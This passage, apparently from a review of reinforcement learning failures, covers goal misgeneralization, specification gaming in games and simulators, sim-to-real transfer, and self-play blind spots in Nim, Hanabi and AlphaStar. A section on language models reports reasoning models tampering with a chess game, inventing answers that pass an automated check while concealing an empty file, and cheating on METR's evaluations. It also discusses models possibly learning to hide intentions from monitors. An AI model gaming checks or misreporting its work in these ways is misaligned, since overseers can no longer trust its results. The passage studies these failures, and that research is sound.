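The regret-based methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. PLR⊥ fills the store with levels from the original mix, and ACCEL also edits stored levels to make similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal when only 1 percent of the original mix were distinguishing levels, and some did so with fewer. In most cases the store came to hold a much larger share of distinguishing levels than the original mix, as the theory predicts.

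The best results came from ACCEL with a program that calculated the highest possible return on each level. It succeeded in all three worlds even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Most games have no such program, so a practical version has to estimate regret by comparing the agent's current return with the best it has ever achieved on that level. If the agent has never opened more than one of three chests and still opens one, the estimated regret is zero and the level looks solved. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training.

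Both methods also struggled when distinguishing levels were very rare. PLR⊥ can replay a distinguishing level only after it has drawn one, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could avoid the failure even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix. This suggests that in CoinRun, an editor that can move the coin might be enough to avoid the failure, even if nobody suspects that the coin's position matters. An editor that could change only platforms and monsters would not fix the problem.

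If the new levels have no reward signal, researchers need a different approach. Armstrong and colleagues generated two candidate goals from unlabeled test levels and had a person choose one. After further training toward the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 65.42 percent for a version that pursued both goals without a person choosing between them. The method belongs to the company where several of the researchers worked, and they don't describe it in enough detail for others to check the result.

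### Goals across training stages

Many agents go through several rounds of training with different goals. Brown and Young studied how this affects behavior in the small mazes described earlier. The goal object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which gives 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object. They then made eight copies of each agent and gave them a second stage of training, with one copy for each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 12 + 12 × 8 = 108 agents for the main analysis.

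Each test maze contained two objects. With one new color and two new shapes, there were 24 objects, which made 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

To check whether an agent's choices between objects were consistent, Brown and Young used Elo scores, the rating system for chess players. Each object gets a score $V$, and the agent should choose object $A$ over $B$ with probability

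$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

A 400-point difference in score means odds of 10 to 1. If an agent favors red crosses over blue crosses by 10 to 1, and blue crosses over blue rings by 10 to 1, it should favor red crosses over blue rings by 100 to 1. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the favorite in the remaining pairs 89.73 percent of the time. This figure comes from a larger set of 298 agents, including some trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

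Shape generally mattered more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the color of the walls, had the weakest. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on red diamonds that strongly preferred red objects and had a much weaker preference for diamonds.

This seems to contradict the yellow gem experiment, but the two studies used different networks, pictures and objects. Brown and Young attribute their result to the type of network, which other researchers had already found to favor shape in image recognition. Their result and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's work on color channels make any general rule about color and shape look doubtful.

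Goals from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross was still drawn to blue objects and to diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. The result changed when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross became more strongly attracted to red, but was much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could noticeably change the agent's final preferences.

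### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from the list of training goals alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a vector $w$ of 10 numbers and simulates training on that. An object's value is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $\phi$ marks the object's color and shape, and $S$ is a table, fitted once for all agents, that controls how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects others. If the object is alone in the maze, the model predicts that the agent reaches it with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$.

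In each simulated stage, $w$ changes in the direction that makes the agent more likely to reach the current goal. The objective also rewards some randomness, so the goal's value settles at $1/\tau$ instead of growing forever. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, which gives a value of about 1.43 and a success rate of about 81 percent.

Training on one goal also raises the value of similar objects. Starting from zero, another object with features $\phi'$ ends up with the value

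$$v' = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\phi' \cdot S S^{\top} \phi}{\phi \cdot S S^{\top} \phi}$$

With the fitted numbers, training on a red cross gives a blue cross a value of 0.90 and a red ring a value of 0.35. The model predicts that an agent going to one of the two will choose the blue cross about 63 percent of the time.

The same arithmetic explains why a shared color reduces what the agent learns about a new shape. After training on a red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 0.60. The second stage has to add only 0.83 to reach 1.43, so the cross shape gains less than it would in a new agent. Psychologists call this blocking: an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. The method also explains why old goals persist. Without a second object in the maze, a training stage changes $w$ only along the direction set by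 its own goal.

The method has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. It predicted the favorite in 87.7 percent of clear cases, or 79.0 percent after discounting episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Brown and Young calculated both percentages on the data they had used for fitting. Their main measure of error, the mismatch between predicted and observed frequencies, rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 when they held out a quarter of the training histories. Treating all outcomes as equally likely gave an error of 0.368, and no model that adds up values for color and shape could get below 0.125.

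A version of the model that used only the last training stage had an error of 0.204, so the earlier stage clearly matters. A version given both goals but not their order had an error of 0.153 on the full data, almost as low as the complete model's. Order does matter in individual cases, but it explains little of the overall variation.

The study used only one random seed per training history, one kind of network and one training algorithm. Brown and Young argue that the large number of similar histories partly makes up for the single seeds. That is reasonable for averages, but similar histories can't show how much two agents with the same history might differ. The 512 white-line agents suggest that a few would differ a lot.

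### Does the policy really have a goal?

One could object that "the agent's goal is to move right" only repeats that the agent moves right. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path $h$ through a level:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(h) = \sum_{g} p(h \mid g)\,\eta(g), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(h) = \sum_{d} p(h \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The sum on the left is the probability of the path for an agent that pursues some goal $g$, averaged over possible goals. The sum on the right is the same average for devices $d$, which follow fixed rules for reacting to what is in front of them. The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities of each goal or device. If the return is low and the path is more probable for an agent with a goal than for a device, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

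On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the probability was 0.067.

The researchers had generated these paths with a program to imitate each kind of failure, so the result shows that the test can separate clear cases, not that the CoinRun agent has a goal. The comparison also favored goal-directed agents, which had access to their coordinates, while devices could detect only whether the next cell was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. The test therefore excluded devices that follow rules such as "go up until you reach the top row, then go right", which leads to the corner from anywhere on an open grid. Including them might have made the result much closer.

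*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) takes the objection further and argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. But a goal can still be a useful summary if it predicts something new. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes MacDermott and colleagues' measure of how well an assumed utility function predicts what an agent does. The maze agents do fairly well by this standard, since 24 scores per agent summarize 276 sets of choices and also predict pairs left out of the fitting.

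Such predictions have limits. The same 2026 paper lists the assumptions under which experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal, including that the agent pursues the goal perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments. The CoinRun agent fits these assumptions poorly because its actor and critic disagree about the end wall. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well past behavior can predict an agent's actions in a new environment, even assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

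Saying that the CoinRun agent "runs right and avoids obstacles" explains the published results about as well as saying that it "wants to get as far right as possible". A level where the only way to the far right first leads back to the left would distinguish between these explanations. Describing the agent as having a goal would be much better justified if it took the detour than if it kept running into the wall.

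## Agents that exploit flaws in the reward or the simulator

The CoinRun agent failed even though its reward was correct. In specification gaming, the unintended behavior earns a high reward, either because the designers chose a poor measure of success or because the simulator contains an error the agent can exploit. Training reinforces any behavior that raises the return, so an agent that finds a flaw by chance tends to exploit it again. If exploiting the flaw earns a higher return than playing as intended, more training makes the agent better at exploiting it.

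### The boat race

OpenAI's boat-racing agent played CoastRunners, a game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents, assuming the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent instead circled in a lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat hits them, and it timed its circles to reach them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

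As an invented example of how circling can win, suppose each target is worth 10 points, the course has 60 of them and the race ends at the finish line. A boat that hits them all gets 600 points. If a circle through three targets takes 5 seconds, circling earns 6 points per second, which matches the perfect race after 100 seconds and reaches 720 points after two minutes. A clumsier agent that hits only one target per circle would have 240 points by then, and might do better by racing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm can find intricate exploits that a weaker one misses. A reward that worked well for one agent may therefore fail for a more capable one.

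Someone who saw only the benchmark scores would have thought the boat was an unusually good racing agent, but anyone who watched it for a minute would have noticed the problem.

A similar case comes from digital evolution, where a program makes random changes to a population of designs and keeps the ones that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such experiments. In one, the researcher Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He scored each creature by how high it raised the block that had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures appeared to jump almost ten times as high as earlier ones. When he watched them, he saw long poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air without jumping.

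Watching an agent doesn't always reveal the flaw. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was trained to grasp an object using human judgments of its behavior. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluator. Because the reward came from those judgments, the evaluator's mistake became a flaw in the reward.

### Energy from nowhere

In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures to swim, rewarding speed through the water. The reward was reasonable, but his simulator at first used the Euler method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each one. This worked well for ordinary movements but was inaccurate for fast ones.

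A weight on a spring shows why. Let $x$ be its position, $v$ its velocity, $\omega$ a number that is larger the faster the spring vibrates, and $h$ the length of a time step. The Euler method computes the next position and velocity as

$$x' = x + h v, \qquad v' = v - h\,\omega^2 x$$

The energy of the spring is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2$. Putting in the new values gives

$$v'^2 + \omega^2 x'^2 = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$$

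Without friction, a real spring's energy would stay constant, but in the simulator it grows at every step. If $h\omega$ is 0.01, the spring gains about 10 percent over 1,000 steps, which might go unnoticed. A spring that vibrates ten times as fast gains 1 percent per step, and after 1,000 steps it has about 21,000 times its original energy.

Sims's creatures gained energy from the same kind of error as the spring. Lehman and colleagues report that some of them twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. When Sims bred creatures to jump, some knocked the corners of two of their body parts together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air. After he fixed the bugs, other creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

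In a later experiment with soft robots, the size of the simulator's error depended on the robot's design. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate across the floor.

A score that looks too good can also reveal a flaw in the simulator. In 1997, Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design a controller for the cable that stops planes as they land on an aircraft carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspect the simulator. The controllers were producing forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

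Flaws in commercial games can stay hidden for a long time. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary method to train a neural network on the Atari game Q\*bert. The network learned to finish the first level in a way that left the game stuck with its platforms blinking, while points kept accumulating until time ran out. This raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The original developers, who had worked on a different version, hadn't known about the bug.

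Lehman and colleagues selected surprising stories from 90 submissions, so their collection can't show how common such exploits are. Most of the stories involve evolutionary algorithms rather than reinforcement learning. Both methods keep whatever raises the score, although they search differently.

### Another simulator or a real machine

A policy that depends on a simulator's error loses its advantage where the error is absent or differs in size. In the spring example, halving the time step reduces the fast spring's gain over the same period from about 21,000-fold to about 150-fold. A real spring gains nothing, and a swimmer that relies on twitching would presumably not move forward in real water.

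Policies that haven't exploited a bug can also fail to transfer because they have adapted too closely to one simulator's friction, delays or motors. A low success rate doesn't distinguish these two causes. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained policies to make a simulated humanoid robot copy 14 motions. An attempt failed if the average error in body position ever exceeded half a meter. Policies trained in a simulator called IsaacSim succeeded 95.7 percent of the time there, so testing only in IsaacSim would have given little sign of a problem. In Genesis, IsaacGym and MuJoCo, the same policies succeeded 60.0, 14.3 and 3.6 percent of the time. All four simulate the same robot, but they differ in details such as how they calculate contact between surfaces.

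Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, saw the problem on a real robot arm. They rewarded policies for throwing a ball as far as possible, which encourages extreme movements and so makes errors in the simulated motors more important. The arm's gears cause lag and uneven friction, which standard simulators model poorly. A policy trained in the unmodified simulator moved erratically on the real arm and didn't throw the ball at all.

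To correct the simulator, they sent test signals to the real motors, recorded several minutes of movement, and trained a second network to adjust the simulated motor forces until the simulated joints moved like the real ones. Of the six simulator versions they compared, this one produced the longest real throws and the smallest difference between simulated and real distances. The correction covers only the arm's motors, so errors elsewhere in the simulator remain.

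### What randomizing the simulator repairs

Another common approach, domain randomization, varies the simulator's physical settings during training. Training then maximizes the average return over these settings, as it does over game levels.

Suppose proper play earns 10 points under any settings, while a trick earns 20 points when it works and nothing when it doesn't. If the trick works in one tenth of the simulated worlds, always using it earns an average of 2 points, so training discourages it. But randomizing the settings won't discourage a trick that relies on an error in the underlying equations, because it earns 20 points under all settings.

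In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) tested the approach on a robot arm that had to push a puck to a target. They randomized 95 settings, including the weight of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the delay between actions. They trained the policies only in simulation. The table shows how often the policies succeeded, and all the simulated tests used randomized physics.

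| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, fixed physics in training | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| No memory, randomized physics | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Sees last 8 states and actions, randomized physics | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Learned memory, randomized physics | 91% | 89% | 28 |

Memory helps because the policy can use earlier movements to estimate how the puck slides and adjust its pushes. The policy with learned memory succeeded in 91 percent of trials with a packet of chips attached to the bottom of the puck. There were too few real trials for the difference between 67 and 70 percent to be meaningful, but the improvement over 0 percent is too large to be chance.

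The benefit depended on which settings the researchers varied. The success rate of the policy with memory on the real arm fell from 89 percent to 29 percent when they fixed the delay between actions in training, to 25 percent when they left out simulated sensor noise, and to 48 percent when they fixed the puck's friction. Researchers therefore have to anticipate which parts of the simulator might be wrong, much as they had to suspect the coin's position in CoinRun.

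Developers can randomize settings such as friction and weight, but the simulator still uses the same method to calculate contacts and advance time, so errors in that method remain. Lei and colleagues found that, for one motion, policies trained in a single simulator with randomized settings succeeded 10 percent of the time in MuJoCo. Training in two simulators at once didn't improve the success rate, but training in three raised it to 100 percent. Fey and colleagues found that randomization alone left their throwing policies unstable on the real arm.

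The case for using several simulators is weaker across all 14 motions. Without randomized settings, policies trained in three simulators succeeded 56.4 percent of the time in MuJoCo. Lei and colleagues emphasize that this is 52.8 percentage points better than training in IsaacSim alone, but training in IsaacGym alone reached 50.0 percent. They also prove that a mixture of simulators can come closer to reality than any single one. The proof assumes that reality lies closer to some blend of the simulators than to any one simulator, and blending won't remove an error that all of them share.

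### Language models that cheat

Similar behavior has appeared in reasoning models, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing before they answer. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues asked such models to beat a chess engine, and some tampered with the game instead of playing. The seriousness depends partly on the instructions, because being asked to win leaves more room for interpretation than being asked to win by legal moves.

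Chess is also only one setting, and an artificial one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight simulated tasks, five of which involve no programming. In one task, a model must answer questions stored in separate files, but one file is empty. A program will check only whether every question has an answer in the right format, and the model has this information. It counts as gaming if the model invents an answer that passes the check and doesn't mention the empty file. Every leading model in the study gamed most of the tasks at least some of the time.

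To test whether reinforcement learning contributes to this, they compared four pairs of models before and after such training. The rate of gaming rose by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms, so a model that gamed 10 percent of tasks before training would game 13 to 27 percent afterward. The average increase was much larger on programming tasks (301 percent) than on the others (43 percent), perhaps because much of the training was on programming. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

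Telling the models not to use a particular exploit reduced gaming in all but one model, which rarely gamed the tasks to begin with. The instruction didn't eliminate the behavior, and a developer can give such a specific instruction only after identifying the exploit.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

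| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model's behavior is the same in all three rows, and changing only the failure criterion moves the estimate by a factor of more than 20. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust, and notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

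### Which cases a better reward would have prevented

A reward for progress along the course could have prevented the boat's behavior. Suppose $\Phi(s)$ measures how far along the course the boat is in state $s$, and a step from $s$ to $s'$ earns $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. A boat that circles back to the same place then earns zero in total, because it loses as much distance on one side of the circle as it gains on the other. OpenAI also thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to prevent the behavior.

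Krcah's creatures also needed a better reward, but finding one took several attempts. He first measured the height of the center of gravity, which favored tall towers that didn't move. He corrected this with a second measure, which the toppling creatures exploited. Measuring the distance from the ground to the body's lowest point at each moment would probably have stopped them, since a toppling pole never gets its whole body far off the ground.

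In Sims's swimming experiment and the robot arm's throws, the reward measured the right thing, but the simulator allowed unrealistic ways to achieve it. A penalty for twitching would have discouraged the swimmers' exploit, but Sims would have had to know about the exploit first, and by then he could fix the physics instead. The Q\*bert case is less clear. If the reward had been for completing levels, the agent would have gained nothing from the blinking platforms, but researchers use Atari scores to compare agents, and by that standard it did extremely well.

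For language models, stricter scoring during a test corrects the result without changing the model. A better reward during training could reduce cheating if it detects cheating reliably. If it catches only obvious attempts, it may favor subtler ones. This is why METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models against their written reasoning, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. METR adds that it might become more worried if future models showed far less misbehavior, because they might have learned to evade detection.

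## What self-play leaves unlearned

Programs trained by self-play can misplay some positions badly because their own moves determine which positions they learn from. This can happen even in board games, where the reward is the result of the game and the rules are exact, so an agent usually has no flawed reward or simulator to exploit.

### The self-play loop

AlphaZero plays games against itself from the opening position, stores the positions that occur, trains its network on them, and then repeats the process with the updated network.

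Suppose the network wrongly rates a strong attack as losing. Both copies avoid it, so the positions that follow it never enter the training data and the rating stays wrong. The copies don't learn to defend against the attack either, which doesn't affect their results until a different opponent plays it. AlphaZero adds random noise to its move probabilities during training, so a copy sometimes tries such a move. But if the attack works only with precise follow-up moves, the copy will probably lose that game, which seems to confirm the low rating.

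One way to interrupt this loop is to start some games from positions other than the usual opening one. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) stored positions after which the search's estimates differed most from the final result, and started some new games from them. When they continued training a strong 9 by 9 Go network this way, its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3 to 78.2 percent. Continuing with ordinary AlphaZero training did not improve the same network. The network therefore still made mistakes that training could correct, but ordinary self-play was no longer correcting them.

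Restarting from stored positions chosen at random didn't help that network either, but *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) found that random restarts made learning faster in Connect Four and 9 by 9 Go.

Choosing positions by their results can also miss errors that both copies of the agent share. If both rate a group of stones as safe and neither attacks it, the group survives and the estimate looks correct, even if a good attack would have captured it.

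### Why Nim is hard to learn from examples

Checking an agent's play in every position requires a game whose correct moves are known, such as Nim. Two players take turns removing counters from heaps, taking one or more from a single heap each turn. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find out who is winning, write the heap sizes in binary and add up each column without carrying, so that an even number of 1s gives 0 and an odd number gives 1. If every column gives 0, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise the player to move can win. For heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3:

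| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum without carrying** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

The player to move loses. If the last heap has 2 counters instead of 3, the ones column contains a single 1 and the sum is 001. The player to move can win by taking the heap of 1, which leaves 2, 4, 4 and 2, with a sum of zero.

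The rule works because a move changes exactly one heap, so it turns a zero sum into a nonzero one. From a nonzero sum, a player can always get back to zero by picking a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping its digits in all the odd columns, which makes the heap smaller. A player who keeps doing this eventually takes the last counter, since the empty board also has a sum of zero.

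Now cover the last heap in the example. If the game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the covered heap holds between 0 and 9 counters. The four visible heaps add up to 3 without carrying, so the player to move loses if the covered heap holds exactly 3 counters and wins otherwise. Any other four visible heaps would also leave exactly one losing size out of ten. If all ten sizes are equally likely, the chance that the player to move is losing is 10 percent before looking at the visible heaps and still 10 percent afterward. (Covering one of the smaller heaps can leave some information, because it has fewer possible sizes.)

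A column's parity is whether it has an odd or even number of 1s, and changing any one digit reverses it. This makes parity hard for a network to learn through small improvements, because a rule that considers most of the heaps may predict the winner no better than one that ignores them all.

### Zhou and Riis's experiments

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022, since revised) trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim, an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available. The smallest board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the larger ones added heaps of 11 and 13. Zhou and Riis compared the policy network's highest-rated move with the known winning moves, and checked whether the value network gave winning positions a positive value and losing positions a negative one.

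| Heaps | Possible positions | Policy network against random choice | Value network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | much better | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | smaller advantage | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | almost no difference | about 50% |

Zhou and Riis treat 50 percent accuracy as chance for the value network, which is correct only if the test contains equal numbers of winning and losing positions. On the five-heap board, the player to move is winning in 3,456 of the 3,840 positions, so a network that always output "win" would also score 90 percent. On the seven-heap board it would score about 94 percent. The value network's 90 percent score is therefore weak evidence that it learned the rule. The policy results are more informative, because choosing moves at random is a proper baseline for them.

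The agent could play one position perfectly and a very similar one badly. At the start of the five-heap game, the policy network gave 97.9 percent probability to the winning move, which is to take the whole heap of 9. With two counters missing from the heap of 7, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, but the network gave 97.4 percent to taking eight, which loses. Search didn't correct the mistake, and only about nine of more than four million playouts went through the winning move.

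In a six-heap position where the network also favored losing moves, though less strongly, search settled on the winning move after about 65,000 playouts. The starting position of the seven-heap game has three winning moves, but search didn't single out any of them in over four million playouts.

Zhou and Riis conclude that agents of this type can handle fewer than ten heaps, although they would have expected 50 or more. They tested no more than seven heaps, with a small network, so the figure applies to their setup and isn't a proven limit. They say they didn't set out to prove that AlphaZero can't master Nim.

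### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, and an expert if it plays the best move in every position that can legally arise. A champion can often avoid positions it would misplay by steering the game toward familiar ones.

Their clearest example is a Nim board with one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2. After that, only single counters remain, so each turn removes exactly one and neither player can make a mistake. An agent that has learned this one move is a champion when it goes first. To be an expert, it would have to tell whether the number of single counters is odd or even in any position with the heap of 2 still on the board.

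Self-play trains agents mainly to win from the normal starting position, since most of its games begin there and it rewards wins. Ratings also measure wins in such games. The seven-heap agent's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training, even though its policy network ended up hardly better than random.

### Is the problem parity or reinforcement learning?

Poor results in Nim could come from the self-play loop or from the network's difficulty with parity. Zhou and Riis ran two controls on the five-heap board to separate these causes.

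The researchers first replaced the networks with tables that store a separate policy and value for each position. A table can't generalize, but it can represent any rule exactly. After the same training, the table's policy was right in about 80 percent of positions, roughly twice the policy network's accuracy. Self-play therefore covered enough positions to teach good play on this small board, but the network didn't learn all it could from them. The table's values were only about as accurate as the network's. A table also wouldn't help on a large board, where most positions never come up in training.

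In the other control, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The agent learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. This shows that the program and its representation of the board work, but the control changes more than parity, because the best strategy is to take one counter in every position. A better comparison would be a game in which the best move depends on the position but not on parity.

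Theory gives limited support to the claim that parity is hard. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) shows that one restricted class of shallow networks can't compute parity on boards of unlimited size. This is weak evidence about whether a particular network can learn a seven-heap board. He also shows that the task becomes easier if the network is also given the previous position. If the sum was zero before the opponent moved, the agent only has to undo the effect of that move and doesn't need to add up all the heaps.

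In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) also tried giving an agent recent positions as extra input. They used Chomp, an impartial game in which players bite pieces off a rectangular grid and lose if they take the poisoned corner, and compared agents' moves with those of an exact solver. On a 9 by 10 board, the ordinary AlphaZero agent chose a correct move 60.9 percent of the time, and the agent given recent positions did so 48.3 percent of the time. Adding the solver's moves to the training targets raised this to 94.8 percent, with no mistakes in 34 of 60 games, so the network could represent much better play than it had learned from self-play.

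### How much carries over to chess and Go

Part of a chess or Go position usually provides some information about the whole. A player who is a rook ahead on the visible half of a chessboard is more likely to be winning, even if the other half is covered. A network can improve by learning such partial clues, and its more accurate estimates then lead to better games to learn from. The near-total failure on seven heaps is therefore a poor guide to how well networks learn chess and Go.

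Some chess positions depend on parity, especially endgames in which a player would prefer not to move. Zhou and Riis built a position that imitates a small game of Nim and gave it to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. Leela's policy network assigned 50.4 percent probability to a losing pawn move and 20.7 percent to the winning one. The value network rated the winning move far higher, and search corrected the mistake almost immediately.

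Search was less successful in a position from a real game against the chess program Stockfish. White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela hadn't found the sequence after exploring more than a million positions. The position doesn't obviously involve parity, but it fits the problem described earlier, in which a policy network gives the right moves too little weight for search to pursue them.

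Connect Four is a broader test than Nim because its strategy and complete solution are well understood and each player has their own discs. Kong and colleagues' AlphaZero agent matched the solver on 78.5 percent of moves across 60 games, but every game had at least one mismatch. In positions reached by random moves, agreement fell to 58.9 percent. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so some mismatches may be slower wins rather than mistakes, but the agent also gave away winning positions. An agent can therefore play well and still have gaps in a game without Nim's parity rule. The cyclic attack on KataGo is a much more dramatic example in Go.

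### Partners with private conventions

In cooperative games, self-play can produce agents that depend on their training partner. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, and they give each other a limited number of hints about color and rank to build five stacks of cards. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a private convention, in which a hint of "blue" leads the partner to play the first card from the left.

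Two agents that train together could learn that the hint "blue" means "play the left card" and "red" means "play the right card", or they could learn the reverse. Both conventions work equally well, so chance decides which one the pair learns. Two agents from different training runs may then misread every hint, although each plays perfectly with its own partner. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that separate runs with similar final scores could learn very different conventions.

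*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) measured how much a self-play agent's score can drop with unfamiliar partners. A leading agent averaged 23.99 points with a copy of itself, 20.99 with agents whose training differed only in the random seed, and 9.15 with humans. A developer who had tested it only with agents from other training runs would have seen a loss of 3 points and might not have expected a loss of almost 15 with humans.

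Other-Play makes arbitrary conventions harder to learn by treating interchangeable features of the game, such as the card colors, as if they had different labels for each partner, so "blue" can't acquire a meaning that "red" doesn't have. People averaged 15.75 with an agent trained this way, which is a large improvement but still far below what the self-play agent scored with a copy of itself.

Training with more partners doesn't necessarily teach an agent to play well with unfamiliar ones. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020), agents trained by self-play did poorly with partners that followed hand-written rules. Agents trained with some of those partners could do well with them but not with unfamiliar partners, and played very badly with copies of themselves.

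The loss also depends on the agent's design. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes an agent that kept its performance when paired with agents from other training runs, while an older self-play agent's performance fell quickly. The paper attributes the improvement to how the new agent represents the game. *The Convention Gap* (2026) cites earlier work in which self-play agents also failed with people in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

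### AlphaStar's league

An agent can also forget how to beat a strategy during self-play, because it stops practicing against any strategy its current copy never uses. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* paper (2019) compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where an agent could switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version each time without making progress.

AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies while seeing only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained it in a league of agents that regularly saved frozen copies of themselves as future opponents. The league had three types of agent:

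- **Main agents** learned to beat everyone. They played themselves in 35 percent of games and mostly earlier members of the league in the rest.
- **Main exploiters** trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses. They are an early example of adversarial policies, which train to make a particular opponent fail and needn't be good at the game otherwise.
- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that no member of the league could beat.

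The league needed a way to keep one rare but effective exploiter from disappearing among hundreds of easy opponents. If a main agent beats opponent $B$ in a share $w_B$ of games, it meets $B$ with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{(1-w_B)^k}{\sum_C (1-w_C)^k}$$

where the sum runs over the candidate opponents and a larger $k$ puts more emphasis on the hardest ones. With $k = 2$ and three opponents that the agent beats 95, 80 and 30 percent of the time, the hardest one appears in 92 percent of these games. Choosing opponents evenly would give it only a third, and in a league of 900 players it would appear about once in 900 games, like a ladder level that training rarely includes.

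In smaller experiments on one map, mixing plain self-play with games against hard past opponents reduced forgetting. Plain self-play's worst win rate against any of its earlier versions averaged 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for the mixture. The exploiters brought further gains:

| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Resistance of the whole league to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
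| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
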